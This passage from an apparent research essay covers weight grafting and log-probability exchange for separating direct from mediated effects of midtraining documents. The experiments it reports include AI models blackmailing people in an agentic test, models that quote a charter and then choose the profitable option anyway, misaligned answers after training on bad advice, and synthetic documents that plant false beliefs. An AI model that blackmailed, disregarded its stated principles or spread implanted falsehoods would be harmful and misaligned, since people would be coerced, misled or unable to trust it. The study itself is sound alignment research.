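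The bottom row is the most encouraging for the protocol. The checkpoints were 6,000 steps apart, both grafts worked, and all three effects were small. Two bases that differ by a few stories in midtraining should resemble this pair more than the others. But the experiment swapped whole stretches of training, so it doesn't estimate the effects of any particular set of documents.

Transferring an update between more distant models takes additional work. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) found that moving an update to a wider vision model by filling the missing entries with zeros greatly reduced performance. Aligning the two models' internal coordinates, using as few as ten calibration samples, made the update useful. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) found that after two versions of a base model were fine-tuned, activity in their attention layers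 was similar but activity in their feed-forward layers differed, so if a transferred update fails, its feed-forward part is a reasonable place to look for the problem.

### Documents in the base weights only

Nutter and colleagues come close to carrying out the protocol for chosen documents. Their "anchored graft" starts with a fine-tuned control model and adds the difference between a base midtrained on the documents and the control base. Rearranging the sum shows that this is A + $u_B$:

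$$(B+u_B)+(A-B)=A+u_B.$$

They also tested the two ordinary models, so they had three of the four needed for the split.

In one experiment, they midtrained Qwen3-14B on about 40,000 synthetic documents describing an AI with a particular concern for animal welfare, mixed with an equal amount of web text. The control base had only web text. Both then went through the same instruction tuning on 200,000 examples. In another, they used released 120-billion-parameter Nemotron models, one of which had trained on documents about a constitution, and measured how often each blackmailed someone in an agentic test. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100:

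| Measure | B + $u_B$ | A + $u_B$ | A + $u_A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: animal-welfare behaviour | 28.6 | 72.4 | 45.9 |
| Qwen: GSM8K | 81.8 | 64.5 | 91.8 |
| Qwen: refusals of safe requests | 5.0 | 31.8 | 7.4 |
| Nemotron: blackmail after supervised fine-tuning | 37 | 1.2 | 31.5 |
| Nemotron: blackmail after reinforcement learning | 45 | 0.2 | 32.5 |
| Nemotron: GSM8K after supervised fine-tuning | 95.5 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
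| Nemotron: refusals of safe requests | 3.6 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

The Qwen graft failed the check on general abilities. It did much worse at mathematics than either ordinary model and refused almost a third of safe requests. The direct effect estimated from its animal-welfare score is 44 points, compared with a total effect of 17, but some of the 44 may come from damage caused by grafting.

The Nemotron graft is more convincing because its general abilities were close to those of the ordinary models. After supervised fine-tuning, the documents directly reduced blackmail by about 36 percentage points, but their total effect was a reduction of only 5.5 points. Something about the update learned from the midtrained base must therefore have added back about 30 points.

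Nutter and colleagues attribute the low rate to the graft avoiding the post-training that can erode the documents' effect. But A + $u_B$ does contain a complete fine-tuning update, learned from the control base. If the graft is valid, fine-tuning doesn't remove the effect in general, and the loss comes from how fine-tuning responded to the midtrained base. One explanation is that some fine-tuning examples conflicted with what the constitutional documents had taught. Training the midtrained base would then counteract those lessons, which the control base had never learned.

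Testing the missing model, B + $u_A$, would show whether the update from the midtrained base increases blackmail in any base or only when combined with the documents' own effect. Nutter and colleagues already had the three sets of weights needed to build it after supervised fine-tuning (both bases and the assistant made from the midtrained one), so this would require only arithmetic and another round of tests. The result would still rest on one model of each type and a single blackmail scenario.

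Their results on false facts are further evidence that a graft can transfer what a model learned from documents without much damage to the recipient's general abilities. The training data for those grafts combined synthetic documents about five false claims, such as Ed Sheeran winning an Olympic sprint, with web text and ordinary conversations. Adding the resulting weight change to the public instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B raised belief in the claims from 10 to 82 per cent. The model's average score for reasoning, knowledge, instruction-following and tool use fell only from 78.9 to 78.1.

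### The grafted ship dispatchers

Baines and colleagues used grafts to test the ship-dispatch charter with reinforcement learning. They midtrained the base version of Gemma-4-26B-A4B on documents about the charter, then added the weight change to Google's instruction-tuned version. For a control graft, they used the weight change from training on unrelated text. They then trained both grafts on the ambiguous task examples.

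Before this task training, the charter graft chose the charter's crew in 26 per cent of conflict cases and the control graft did so in 17 per cent. The control graft also gave more unreadable answers, 43 per cent compared with 26 per cent. Among answers that chose either the charter's crew or the most profitable one, the charter graft chose the charter's crew 45 per cent of the time and the control graft 38 per cent.

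This early comparison isolates a direct effect, because both grafts contain the same instruction-tuning update. However, the charter graft had 190 million tokens of midtraining documents and the control had 50 million, so some of the difference may reflect the amount of training rather than the charter.

In the full results, after supervised training on the task, the charter graft chose the charter's crew in 40 per cent of cases and the control did so in 20 per cent. Baines and colleagues elsewhere give the uplift as 34 per cent. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 per cent. Neither comparison isolates a direct effect, because the task training came after the graft and could have taught the two models different things.

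With written reasoning, the charter graft had a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one after 256 steps. It often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the more profitable crew anyway. Separating the direct and mediated effects in these later results would require subtracting the weights before task training from those after it and swapping the resulting updates between the grafts.

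### Exchanging log-probabilities

Emulated fine-tuning makes a similar exchange in a model's outputs. Mitchell and colleagues developed it in 2023 to study what happens when a large model's pretraining is combined with a small model's fine-tuning, or the reverse. Proxy-tuning, published in 2024, is almost the same method.

*Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) gives the reasoning behind the exchange. Fine-tuning raises the probability of some responses and lowers that of others, so the change in log-probability can serve as a reward. To apply B's fine-tuning to A, one looks for the distribution $\pi$ that earns a high reward while staying close to A:

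$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{B+u_B}(y)}{\pi_B(y)}\right]-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_A).$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The solution is the rule given earlier, which adds the change in B's log-probabilities to A's and rescales the result.

Suppose fine-tuning raises B's probability of consent from 10 to 50 per cent. The odds of consent rise from 1:9 to 1:1, a ninefold increase. If A's probability of consent is 25 per cent, its odds are 1:3. Multiplying them by nine gives 3:1, or 75 per cent.

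This method doesn't require parts to be compatible inside the network, so it avoids the main risk of a weight graft. But it requires running three models for every response, and it can't show how an update would use a feature that doesn't yet affect A's outputs. The two methods can therefore give different results even when both work as intended.

If the estimates agree on the direct effect, poor fit is unlikely to explain the result. If they disagree, the researcher should check the graft's general abilities. Hidden features are a plausible explanation if the graft is capable, but if it is damaged, the weight-based estimate is doubtful.

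### Checks on a grafted model

The easiest thing to check is general ability: a grafted assistant should be about as good as the ordinary ones at mathematics, following instructions and using tools, and it should not refuse many more safe requests. Nutter and colleagues also tested whether models could distinguish real things from invented ones. The Qwen graft gave made-up names an average 50 per cent chance of being real. The ordinary midtrained model's average was only five points above the control's, so the documents alone don't explain the graft's high average.

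These tests can miss a failure that affects only the behaviour of interest. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on conversations containing bad medical or risky financial advice. When they trained the instruction-tuned model directly, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 15 and 17 per cent of the time. When they instead trained the base model and added the resulting weight change to the instruction-tuned model, the rates were 0.13 and 0 per cent.

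Multiplying the weight change by 2.5 to 3 raised the rates to 12 to 16 per cent, and the answers remained mostly coherent. At normal strength, the change apparently still carried the behaviour, but too weakly to show. This is a serious warning for the protocol, because fine-tuning updates also come from conversations. An exchange between two similar base models may work better than one between a base model and an assistant, but a finding of no mediated effect would be more convincing if the behaviour were also absent with a stronger update. Results at the higher strength would only help to diagnose a poor fit, because the effect is defined at normal strength.

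Small doses are useful for the opposite reason. Instead of replacing B with A, the researcher can add a fraction $s$ of the difference between them:

$$B+s(A-B)+u_B.$$

If 10 per cent of the difference raises the log-odds of consent by 0.2 and the full difference raises them by 2, the direct effect is roughly proportional to the dose. If general ability collapses at 60 per cent, the result at 100 per cent is suspect. Researchers can also compare the effect at very small doses with the first-order estimate $g^\top(A-B)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the log-odds at $B + u_B$.

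Another check is to average the two ordinary assistants' weights and measure how capable the resulting model is. This average is also the midpoint between the two grafts, because each pair contains A, B, $u_A$ and $u_B$ once. Lin and colleagues found that transfer worked best between models in a linearly connected region, where mixtures of the models' weights also perform well. If the averaged model is much less capable than both ordinary assistants, the grafts probably lie outside such a region.

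Further fine-tuning would improve many models that perform poorly after receiving another base's update, but it would invalidate the causal test. When Lin and colleagues gave the final OLMo 2 checkpoint the update from the earliest one, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 65.5 to 19.6 per cent. Additional fine-tuning raised it to 78.6 per cent. The transfer is meant to hold the update fixed, but further fine-tuning would add an update that depends on the receiving base.

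### Patching activations instead of weights

Activation patching can also compare two models on one prompt, instead of one model on two prompts. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same input, then replaced the outputs of selected components in the base model with those from the fine-tuned model. This measures how much of the fine-tuned model's advantage the base model gains from the patch. If fine-tuning changed only a few components, patching all the changed components reproduces the fine-tuned model's output exactly.

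Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, but a few components can account for most of its effect. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, patching five components recovered more than 90 per cent of the improvement gained by patching every candidate component, on questions about general knowledge and biomedicine. The candidates excluded the layers that convert between tokens and internal activity. Asiaee measured the probability of the reference answers, so the result doesn't establish that the patched model would write equally good answers by itself.

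The effect of patching several components together may differ from the sum of their individual effects. Suppose one component passes its output to another, which determines the answer. Patching either one could recover the whole improvement, so adding their scores would count it twice. Asiaee therefore used the individual scores to choose components and then measured their joint effect directly.

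This method finds where the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version passes through the network, but not which pretraining documents caused that difference. Patching also creates what Asiaee calls a "chimera", because the base weights process activations that the fine-tuned model produced. Those activations reflect both the original weights and the fine-tuning update in earlier layers, so patching them is not the same as transferring the update.

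A researcher could combine patching with the exchange of updates. B + $u_B$ and A + $u_B$ have the same fine-tuning update, so any difference between their answers to a shutdown prompt is a direct effect of the stories. Patching activity from A + $u_B$ into B + $u_B$ would show which components produce that effect. Patching activity from B + $u_A$ into B + $u_B$ would do the same for the mediated effect. Patching between the two ordinary assistants could find components that matter to the total effect, but it could not separate the direct effect from the mediated one, because both may depend on the same components.
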